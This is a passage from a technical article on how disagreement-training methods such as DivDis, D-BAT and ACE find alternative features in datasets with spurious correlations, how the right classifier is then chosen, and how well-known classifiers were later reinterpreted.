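This would work if expression and word were the most obvious differences between the pictures. But a clustering algorithm might instead group faces by hair, skin colour or pose, and at a mix rate of 10% each group of conflict examples would make up only about 5% of the pool. The reader conceded that the method would probably not win, because the clustering step ignores the information in the labels about which differences matter. The objection is stronger against the simplest artificial tests, such as the two-dimensional test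 of ACE, where the data consists of four tight clusters of points. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

### Early results

On fully correlated Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% for DivDis in 2022. An ordinary ensemble, consisting of two networks trained independently, reached 34.8%. Picking the better of those two networks with the same few extra labels that DivDis used raised this only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from the disagreement training. The results on their other tests varied more:

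| Label | Shortcut | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

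DivDis did worse than ordinary training on wavy hair. The ordinary network's 71.9% suggests it was already relying mainly on hair, which would have left DivDis little to correct.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the joined pictures. It identified the clothes with 94.8% accuracy and the vehicles with 73.3%, while accuracy with ordinary training stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replaced the pool with pictures of other objects, such as digits joined to frogs and cats, D-BAT's accuracy fell to 89.0% for clothes and 58.0% for vehicles. So a pool can help even if it contains none of the objects of interest, though this one helped much less with vehicles, the harder feature.

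Evidence on naturally occurring shortcuts is harder to interpret. On the tissue images in Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues reported 90.4% accuracy at a new hospital, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 93.1% for D-BAT when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital and 88.8% when they came from a different one, against 80.3% for ordinary training. These gains are useful, but they do not show that either method recovered a particular neglected feature, because nobody had established which features the original networks relied on.

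The chest X-rays are a clearer case because the shortcut is known, which is to treat a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis scored 0.737 and ordinary training scored 0.717, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was small, and Lee and colleagues had to know which patients had drains, because they built the pool with equal numbers of patients with and without them.

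### A pool that suits one method can mislead another

In 2023, Benoit and colleagues examined how much these results depend on the pool. They compared D-BAT with a sequential version of DivDis, which trains its classifiers one after the other, as D-BAT does. This isolated the effect of the two disagreement losses. The figures below give mix rates where the study used spurious ratios.

They began with points in a square. The labelled points fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters. The correct rule separates left from right, and the shortcut separates top from bottom. Every classifier is a straight line through the centre, and the first one has already learned the shortcut. The second classifier then ends up in different places depending on the pool:

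| Mix rate | Where the pool's points are | Second classifier, D-BAT | Second classifier, sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only the top-right and bottom-left quarters | The correct rule | A diagonal between the correct rule and the shortcut |
| 50% | All four quarters equally | The opposite of the shortcut | The correct rule |

At a mix rate of 100%, the correct rule disagrees with the shortcut on the whole unlabelled pool, as D-BAT requires, and also fits the labels. At 50%, half the pool resembles the labelled points, and the correct rule agrees with the shortcut there. Only the opposite of the shortcut disagrees with it on the whole pool, so D-BAT chooses that rule even though it misclassifies the entire labelled set.

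That last step of the proof assumes that classifiers are always completely certain, so a single agreement makes the loss infinite. Benoit and colleagues trained real classifiers on 500 labelled points and 5,000 unlabelled ones. As the mix rate fell from 100% to 50%, the second boundary turned gradually from the correct rule towards the opposite of the shortcut.

Sequential DivDis looks for a classifier that agrees with the shortcut on exactly half the pool. At a mix rate of 50%, the correct rule does so. If the mix rate m is higher, the ordinary examples supply agreement on only 1 − m of the pool, so the classifier has to follow the shortcut on some conflict examples as well. The share of conflict examples it gets wrong is

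(m − 0.5) / m,

which is a third at a mix rate of 75% and a half at 100%.

The same pattern appeared in pictures of digits joined to vehicles. D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 100%, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at 50%. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. As the mix rate approached zero, the accuracy of all the methods fell to chance level. Changing the weight of the disagreement loss did not fix the problem, even when Benoit and colleagues used labelled data to choose the best weight for each pool.

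The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut. The table gives average accuracy:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method still did best at its predicted mix rate, but by less than two points. Having any conflict examples at all helped far more, adding between 8 and 13 points. D-BAT also did well on clothes at a mix rate of 50%, reaching 94.8% when Pagliardini and colleagues paired digits and clothes at random in the pool. The 30-point drop therefore shows what can happen with an imperfect pool, but it is probably not typical.

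### The network matters as much as the pool

Benoit and colleagues also kept the pool fixed and changed the network, testing ten combinations of architecture and pretraining method on two tasks. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on fully correlated Waterbirds for five of these combinations. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with each other. MoCo-v2 and MAE are methods for pretraining on unlabelled images.

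| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

Using the second-best of the ten networks instead of the best lowered D-BAT's score by about 10 points and DivDis's by about 21. On the other task, recognising household and office objects in different styles of picture, the drops were 17 and 15 points, and a different network was best. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which network would work best. The network with the highest ImageNet score, ViT-B/16 with MAE, did much worse than the best network on both tasks.

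The best DivDis result in the table, 70.5%, is also 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same task. Benoit and colleagues used another version of the dataset and turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training, to make the comparison with D-BAT fair. Either change could explain the gap. Two careful runs of the same code differed by this much, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between methods.

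A mathematical argument helps explain why the network matters so much. Suppose a pool has four pictures. There are seven sets of answers such that any two agree on at most two pictures and none gets more than two right. Seven classifiers could therefore disagree strongly with each other and all be no better than guessing. For a pool of N pictures, where N is a power of two, there can be 2N − 1 such classifiers. Benoit and colleagues conclude that disagreement alone can't efficiently lead to the intended feature. The network also has to be biased towards meaningful features over arbitrary sets of answers, and pretraining seems to supply much of that bias.

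The best network can also change with the pool. Benoit and colleagues found two shortcuts that each fitted all the labelled pictures. A convolutional network tended to learn one, and a simpler, fully connected network tended to learn the other. The researchers then made two pools. In the first, the simpler network's shortcut always contradicted the correct label, while the convolutional network's shortcut was unrelated to it. In the second, the two shortcuts were swapped. On the first pool, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simpler network and 56.7% with the convolutional one. On the second, it scored 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively. This is what we would expect from the example with the square, because D-BAT works best when the pool contradicts whatever its first classifier has learned.

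### Training more than two classifiers

Training more classifiers may not help when the first two miss the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues trained up to five, using the second-best network for each task and method, and found no meaningful improvement. On the birds, D-BAT's second classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy, 57.1%, and the next three scored about 45% each. The best DivDis head stayed between 48% and 52%. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis got worse. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the disagreement loss over every pair of heads, of which there are 2,016 with 64 heads, makes the loss harder to minimise.

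However, Waterbirds was designed with only two features. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, all completely correlated with a binary label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on clothes from 62.5% to 66.1%. For the hardest of the four pictures, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing, although a network trained directly on that feature reached 68.7%. Extra heads can help when there are more features to find, but they do not make up for a feature being hard for the network to learn.

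### ACE across five mix rates

ACE was designed to depend less on the exact mix rate. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues compared it with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six fully correlated datasets: points on a plane, two kinds of joined picture, Waterbirds, CelebA and sentence pairs. They tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with three random seeds per setting, and measured accuracy on both features.

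DivDis was again most accurate at a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a bound of 50% did better than every other method at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. ACE with a bound of 10% did best of all the methods at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose, even though the bound was still below the true rate, as ACE assumes. ACE therefore needs a bound that is fairly close to the true rate as well as below it, perhaps because a low bound makes it ignore most of the conflict examples.

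Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete:

| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The difference between ACE and DivDis on birds is smaller than the variation between DivDis's own runs. The difference on backgrounds is almost 18 points, much too large to be explained by that variation. In this dataset, a head that follows backgrounds is penalised because the bird labels contradict the background in 5% of the labelled pictures. When Daniels and colleagues gave the second head correct background labels instead, DivDis reached 92.4% on backgrounds and ACE 94.8%. ACE's advantage on backgrounds therefore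 came mostly from handling labels that were wrong for one of its heads.

Both older methods scored lower in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for D-BAT on ordinary Waterbirds, and Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of at least 81% for DivDis. Tuning may be part of the reason. Daniels and colleagues chose the weight of each disagreement loss without labels from the pool, which is realistic, but their criterion suits ACE best. They gave D-BAT a weight of 0.15 on the bird data, and noted that its developers had found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

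Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to decide which head to score on birds and which on backgrounds, so their results look better than a user could expect. The figures show that the heads included a good classifier for each feature, but not that a user could have told which was which. Benoit and colleagues similarly assumed that someone could always pick the best classifier. The comparisons with DivDis and D-BAT also deserve some caution, because Aligned AI partly funded the work, two of the authors work there, and the paper describes the method as "patent pending". However, the finding that each of those methods has its own best mix rate agrees with an earlier finding by Benoit and colleagues.

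Another test used language models and the sensor-tampering benchmark. ACE with a bound of 10% did better than DivDis on both tasks, one about guarding a diamond and one about written stories. A specialised method did best on both, although ACE came within one point of it on the diamond task. The specialised method had the advantage of being able to use sensor readings from the pool, which ACE could not.

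### Estimating the mix rate from the loss

To choose a bound for ACE without knowing the mix rate, Daniels and colleagues train it with a range of bounds and look for a rise in the held-out loss. This loss has a labelled part and a disagreement part, neither of which needs labels for the pool.

The disagreement part is an average over the pictures that ACE selects. It should therefore stay about the same as the bound increases, then rise once the bound passes the true mix rate and ACE runs out of conflict examples. For the invented brightness and tank detectors, in a balanced pool with a mix rate of 25%, the disagreement loss would be:

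| Bound | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.15 | 2.07 | 2.62 |

A user would see the loss jump after 25% and set the bound at or just below that level. In practice the jump is less sharp, because the heads are trained from scratch for each bound and can partly adapt by disagreeing about other things. Daniels and colleagues therefore used a cutoff, taking the highest bound whose loss was still within roughly the best 20% of those they had tried.

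They call this threshold ad hoc because they set it using the true mix rates and test accuracy. They define the 20% both as a percentile and as a share of the range of losses, and these definitions can give different bounds. The procedure also takes many training runs, but unlike annotating a random sample, it can be used when nobody has named the second feature yet.

The same loss can help decide when to stop training. Daniels and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between ACE's held-out loss and its accuracy on the test set. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. The labelled part of the loss was misleading on its own for ACE, because a better fit to held-out labelled data tended to go with lower test accuracy. This makes sense, since the shortcut fits the labelled data perfectly.

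### Disagreement about something irrelevant

Even with a suitable mix rate, the classifiers can satisfy all three methods by disagreeing about a feature that has nothing to do with the label. Suppose none of the labelled photographs shows snow but some in the unlabelled pool do. One head could classify every photograph by brightness, and the other could do the same except in snow, where it gives the opposite answer. Both would fit every label. If the pool had enough bright and dark snowy photographs, the heads would disagree as much as ACE requires without either having learned anything about tanks.

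The risk is greatest when the whole pool came from a different camera from the training data. A second classifier could then use brightness one way for one camera and the opposite way for the other, which would fully satisfy D-BAT's objective. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the pool from the training data is easier than learning another feature of the objects. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement on unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. They suggest penalising the network for representing the two sets of inputs differently, which would make it harder to base an answer on the camera.

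A practitioner can look for this failure without labelling the pool for tanks. One sign is that the heads disagree too often. If people expect conflict examples to be rare but the heads disagree on 60% of the pool, the heads are probably using something else. Another sign is disagreement about pictures that closely resemble the labelled ones, such as a plainly visible tank in bright light. Looking at the most disputed pictures should also help, because a person would easily notice if nearly all of them contained snow.

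Retraining the heads with new random seeds is a weaker check. If the second head changes completely each time, it has probably not learned a clear feature, but a head that stays the same may still have learned the wrong one. Benoit and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs, where the correct rule divided ten kinds of object into two groups of five. They took the answers that D-BAT and DivDis had produced, trained pairs of new networks to reproduce them, and measured how often each pair agreed on new photographs. The pairs agreed on 82% and 81% of them, almost the same as the 83% for the correct labels and well above the 63% for random ones. Yet the D-BAT and DivDis classifiers were right only 60% and 57% of the time, so they had learned rules that networks learn consistently but that were not the intended one. An arbitrary division of ten kinds of object is, however, a harder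 target than the presence of a tank.

The most direct check is to edit the input. If the practitioner suspects that a head responds to the camera, they can give some labelled photographs the colours and compression of the second camera and run both heads again. This edit doesn't change the objects or the relative brightness of the scenes, so a head that relies on either should make the same predictions as before. If one head's predictions reverse, that head is responding to the camera.

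## Deciding which feature the labels were meant to teach

Someone with an old tank detector can use disagreement training to produce two new heads that both fit the labels perfectly. With only the unlabelled pool, they can tell which head the old detector resembles. To choose the head that does the intended job, they also need to know something, though often very little, about what the labels were for.

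### Matching the old classifier to the alternatives

The simplest comparison is to run the old detector and both heads on the pool and count how often the detector gives the same answer as each head. This works like counting with annotated features, except that the heads' answers replace the annotations.

It is better to count how often the detector matches each head only on the photographs where the heads disagree. At a low mix rate, the heads agree on most of the pool, so the detector's total matches with each would be close whichever head's feature it used. If it matched each head about equally often on the photographs where they disagree, it would probably be using a mixture of the two features, or one that neither head had learned.

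The next step is to show a person the inputs on which the old detector and its rival differ most. Leask and colleagues needed only two such pictures for their tank detector. Showing ten or twenty is safer, because any two photographs differ in many ways. The person may be able to name the feature each classifier relies on, but to choose between the classifiers they only need to say which answers are right.

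### Labelling the most disputed inputs

Lee and colleagues call this *active querying*. For each input x in the pool, they add up the differences between the heads' predictions,

Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|,

over all pairs of heads i and j. They rank the inputs by this total, have someone label the top *m*, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. If both heads give a bright tank a probability of 0.9, the difference is 0 and the picture goes to the bottom of the list. If they give a dark tank 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 0.8 and it goes near the top.

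With two heads and two categories, exactly one head is right about each disputed input. If one head is right about all of them, a single label is enough to identify it. If the better head is right about 90% of them, a user who labels one randomly chosen disputed input will pick the wrong head 10% of the time. A user who labels five and picks the head that is right about most of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

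On the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, Lee and colleagues needed one actively chosen label, or about 32 randomly chosen ones, to find the better head. They used 16 labels in most of their other experiments.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" also compared DivDis with two methods that use extra labels for training. One added labelled conflict examples to the ordinary training set. The other, deep feature reweighting, trained a new last layer on a balanced set. On fully correlated versions of the bird and face data, DivDis with 4 labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. DivDis had one advantage, since it also learned from the unlabelled pool. But the comparison shows that choosing between two finished classifiers takes much less information than training a new one.

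Labels on inputs where all the candidates agree would not have helped with the choice, because such inputs cannot change which candidate is most accurate (Kuboyama, 2026, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*). In that paper's 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels on the inputs where candidates disagreed were always enough to identify the most accurate one.

They never settled the choice when the measure also took confidence into account. Such a measure matters if the classifier will answer only when it is confident and pass other cases to a person. Two detectors can then make identical mistakes and still differ in value, because only one makes them confidently. Kuboyama found that settling this choice required labelling more than half the pool on average, even with the best possible selection of inputs.

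### More than two candidates

With more heads, a single label usually leaves several candidates. If four heads split two against two, one label eliminates at most two of them. The ranking favours such even splits, but the top-ranked inputs may all split the heads the same way, in which case labelling more of them would add little.

This may be one reason why labelling the most disputed inputs is unreliable when there are many candidates. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, compared ways of choosing among 9 to 240 classifiers on 26 tasks. Labelling the most disputed inputs did worse than labelling random inputs on 14 of those tasks by their main measure, which is how far each chosen classifier fell short of the best one, added up over the first 100 labels.

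The CODA method estimates how often each classifier confuses each pair of categories. It then selects the input whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which classifier is best. On more than half the tasks, it found a classifier within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. It did much worse than labelling randomly chosen inputs on two tasks that combined categories of unequal size with heavily biased classifiers. On one of these, it chose a classifier that gave the same answer for every input.

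CODA also starts by assuming that the candidates' combined answer is usually right. This is reasonable for classifiers that different people trained for the same task, but it is a poor starting point for heads trained to disagree, especially if several of them follow the shortcut.

It is also risky to stop checking once a method seems to have settled. In *AgentSSL* (2026), active methods with 25 labels or fewer chose much better programs than methods that used no labels. But on one task, CODA and another method found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then, after 40 labels, suddenly switched to one with 30% worse accuracy.

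### How many random labels are enough

Random labels are less efficient, but people can collect them before training the heads, and they give an unbiased estimate of each head's accuracy. Lee and colleagues prove that the following number is enough to choose the best head:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ².

N is the number of heads, and δ is the acceptable probability of choosing the wrong head. Δ is the difference in error rate on the pool between the best and second-best heads. The logarithms are natural.

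The proof uses the fact that the best head must rank first if every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that one head's measured error is further off than this is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). The probability that at least one of N heads is that far off is therefore at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

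With two heads and a 5% chance of error, the numerator is 2(log 4 − log 0.05) = 8.76. An accuracy gap of 0.5 then requires 36 labels (8.76/0.25 = 35.1, rounded up), and a gap of 0.3 requires 98.

If one head is always right and the other always follows the shortcut, the gap equals the mix rate. In that case, a random sample only has to include one conflict example, so the bound asks for far more labels than necessary:

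| Mix rate | Labels required by the bound | Random labels for a 95% chance of a conflict example | Active querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 98 | 9 | 1 |
| 5% | 3,506 | 59 | 1 |

The bound has to allow for both heads being imperfect. Adding heads has little direct effect on it. With a gap Δ of 0.5, for example, 20 heads need 54 labels. But two of the 20 may be nearly identical, which makes Δ tiny and the bound very large. This is harmless in practice, because either head would do.

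### Choosing without new labels

The original labelled pictures are sometimes enough to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps, on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles. Both heads gave the same answer for each labelled picture, but one heatmap highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. The researchers knew the vehicle was the intended feature, so they could choose a head from a single picture. They suggest that a program could make the same comparison where people have already outlined the relevant objects.

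Using heatmaps to pick out the intended feature requires someone to know what that feature is, and the two features must be in different parts of the picture. For a tank in bright sunlight, both heatmaps might highlight the tank, one because of its shape and the other because of its glare. Heatmaps can also highlight features that a classifier ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found with hospital tags.

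Choosing the simplest hypothesis would need neither labels nor a person, but it would bring back the original problem. Arbital's wiki article *inductive ambiguity* illustrates this with the tank story, in which "brighter pixels" is by far the simplest concept that fits the labels. The article therefore recommends detecting that several simple concepts fit instead of assuming that the user meant the simplest.

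### Estimating how much the choice matters

A classifier trained to disagree with the old detector can also be useful before anyone decides which feature the labels were meant to teach. Pagliardini and colleagues derived D-BAT from the idea that the old detector's error on the pool is limited by how much a classifier that fits the labels can disagree with it there.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this idea into a numerical limit. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers h and c as

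D(h, c) = disagreement rate on the pool − disagreement rate on labelled inputs.

If c always gave the correct answer, its disagreement with h would be h's error rate. The old classifier's error on the pool is therefore its error on labelled inputs plus D(h, truth). Nobody knows the truth on the pool, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a *critic* c to agree with h on the labelled inputs and disagree with it on the pool as much as possible. They then assume that

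D(h, truth) ≤ D(h, c).

In words, the correct answers do not depart from the old classifier's more than the critic's answers do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the old classifier's error on inputs like those in the pool is then at most

error on labelled inputs + D(h, c) + √[ (n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm) ],

where n and m are now the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs used for the measurement. The last term allows for chance. Suppose an invented detector is wrong on 1% of 2,000 held-out labelled pictures. A critic disagrees with it on 1% of those pictures and on 48% of 2,000 from the pool. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 + 0.47 + 0.08 = 0.56, so the detector could be wrong on up to 56% of such pictures.

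D(h, c) stays the same if h and c swap places, so a detector that correctly recognised tanks would get a similar limit if the critic followed brightness. A high limit therefore doesn't show that the detector is bad, but it is a reason to ask a person for labels. A low limit suggests that the choice between hypotheses hardly matters on this pool.

The assumption can fail if the critics are too restricted. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which read either the old network's activations or only its output scores. A critic that reads only the scores is a poor choice for a brightness detector, because if the scores reflect only brightness, the critic cannot separate dark tanks from dark forests. The limit could then be low even though the detector misses every dark tank.

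On image benchmarks, the true error never exceeded the limit when critics used the activations, though the limit was off by 28 percentage points on average. When critics used only the scores, the limit held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 points. The best of four earlier methods was off by only 7 points, but it underestimated the error 70% of the time. These figures exclude networks trained to represent labelled and unlabelled inputs similarly. That training also makes it harder for a critic to disagree with the network only on the unlabelled pool, and the limit based on scores held in only 75% of cases for these networks.

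The limit also depends on finding a critic that disagrees enough. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two categories, earlier training losses can fail to find the greatest discrepancy even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic. One of these losses rewards a critic for spreading its probability evenly over all the categories that the old classifier didn't choose, which has nothing to do with whether the two disagree. They propose the loss

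−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the critic gives to the old classifier's answer. How the critic divides the remaining probability makes no difference.

The new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. With only two categories, as in a tank detector, it is equivalent to the earlier losses. Even with the new loss, the limit failed more often than it should have when δ was small. Some of the networks that Marchant and colleagues tested were trained to make the two sets look alike, which may partly explain the failures.

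Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use the same idea to test whether new inputs differ from the training data in a way that could make a classifier less accurate. They train new classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs, then repeat this with batches of ordinary inputs. The test raises an alarm if disagreement is unusually easy to produce on the new batch. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected tissue images from a different hospital in 97% of trials with ten images, compared with 42% for the best competing method. The new classifiers are all of the same type as the original, and Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss harmful shifts if that type is unsuitable.

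### When no single head is right

Active querying always selects a head, even if none of them matches what the user wanted. The user may want both features, for instance. Someone looking for clear photographs of tanks would reject both a bright forest and a dark tank. The tank head is right about the forest and the brightness head is right about the dark tank, so a single label would select whichever head is right about that picture. Labelling one picture of each kind would show that the user requires both features.

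The sensor-tampering benchmark has a similar structure. Daniels and colleagues note that, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, the intended classifier should answer "no" wherever the hypotheses disagree. Combining the heads with such a rule can therefore be better than choosing one head.

The labels may have been meant to teach neither feature. The heads may have learned to disagree about snow, or there may be fewer heads than features that fit the labels. If two heads are each right about roughly half of the disputed inputs, neither matches the intended feature well. A score of 9 to 7 on 16 labels is a reason to look for another hypothesis rather than keep the head with 9. Both heads can also be wrong where they agree, and active querying never selects those inputs for labelling. Labelling a small random sample would reveal these errors, though it wouldn't help decide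 which head is better.

In other cases, people disagree about the right answer. One of Lee and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs used "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut. But some annotators may find people more attractive when they smile, and for them smiling is part of what the label means. Asking one more person to label a disputed face reveals only that person's view. Asking several people and recording their answers separately would be more informative, because an average could hide two consistent but different standards.

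A concept can also become unclear outside the situations people had in mind when they chose the labels. *Concept Extrapolation*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. A more ordinary example is whether a burnt-out tank or an inflatable decoy counts as a tank. If the labelled set contained only working tanks and empty forests, the labellers never had to decide. Someone can decide now, but that adds to the definition of "tank" instead of recovering what the labels meant. Until then, keeping all the heads and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, as Daniels and colleagues suggest, is more sensible than choosing one, because the user can send disputed pictures to a person.

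## Earlier classifiers reinterpreted

Researchers have reexamined several well-known classifiers and changed their minds about which features produced the results. In the five cases below, high accuracy on data like the training data did not show which features the classifier relied on. A second method sometimes pointed to a different feature from the one first proposed.

### Texture or shape in ImageNet networks

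The usual explanation was once that convolutional networks recognise a cat by its shape, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with the conflict examples described earlier, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, so that errors on the combined images would be easier to interpret.

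When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For the networks, the figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with 22.1% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were strongly biased towards texture.

They also showed that small details are almost enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When trained and tested on these pictures, the same kind of network scored 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Of this ResNet-50's answers to the conflict examples that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% matched the shape, compared with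 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training pictures and was not fixed by the network's design.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one feature at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall outline. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, which they call local shape. A smoothing filter reduces fine texture while keeping most edges, and a greyscale version removes colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

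| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, but only 28% when the small pieces were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. Some designs, including MobileNetV3, still depended heavily on local shape.

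### Why the two experiments disagree

A conflict example shows which of two features determines a classifier's answer when they indicate different categories, while suppression shows how well the classifier performs without one of them. The same network can prefer texture in the first test and depend on shape in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network adds up points for each category and chooses the one with the most, provided it has at least 2. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 3 points to "cat" and the fur 1. The network still recognises the cat without the fur, but not without the shape. In a conflict example, elephant skin covers both the cat and the background, and contributes 4 points to "elephant". That is more than the 3 points from the cat's shape, so the network classifies the image as an elephant.

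Burgert and colleagues raise this objection to the original images, in which the texture usually extended across the background. The results for people also show that they can prefer a feature without needing it much. In the first experiment, people nearly always chose the shape, but in the second they lost less than 4% of their accuracy when shuffling disrupted the overall outline. The answer buttons in the first experiment showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have caused part of the preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead.

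The two teams also draw the line between shape and texture in different places. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues object that such textures contain local shapes. Some answers counted as texture in the first experiment could therefore count as local shape in the second.

The second experiment also has a problem, because it suppressed the features by different amounts. Burgert and colleagues found that nearly the same smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both incomplete suppression and such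 artefacts. However, stronger smoothing still had little effect on networks that they had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other collections of everyday photographs, so the unequal amounts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Kim and colleagues criticise both designs. They found that the "shape" in the conflict examples mostly reflected edges, not silhouettes, and that the textures still contained traces of shape. The examples also didn't control the balance between shape and texture, and in one, an elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable. They also argue that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully account for fine-grained texture.

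An alternative test uses 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet correctly classified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The networks can therefore use either kind of information alone, but the test doesn't show which they rely on more for the same object, because the shapes and textures belong to different categories.

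The original finding still holds for those conflict examples, where the networks of 2018 gave the texture's category much more often than people did. But it no longer supports the general claim that these networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture. The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image it classifies. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of image, it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

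Both experiments used labels. The first needed the categories of the two source pictures, and the second needed the correct category to calculate accuracy. A version of the second could use an unlabelled pool by counting how often smoothing or shuffling changes the network's prediction.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the source and the diagnosis were completely correlated.

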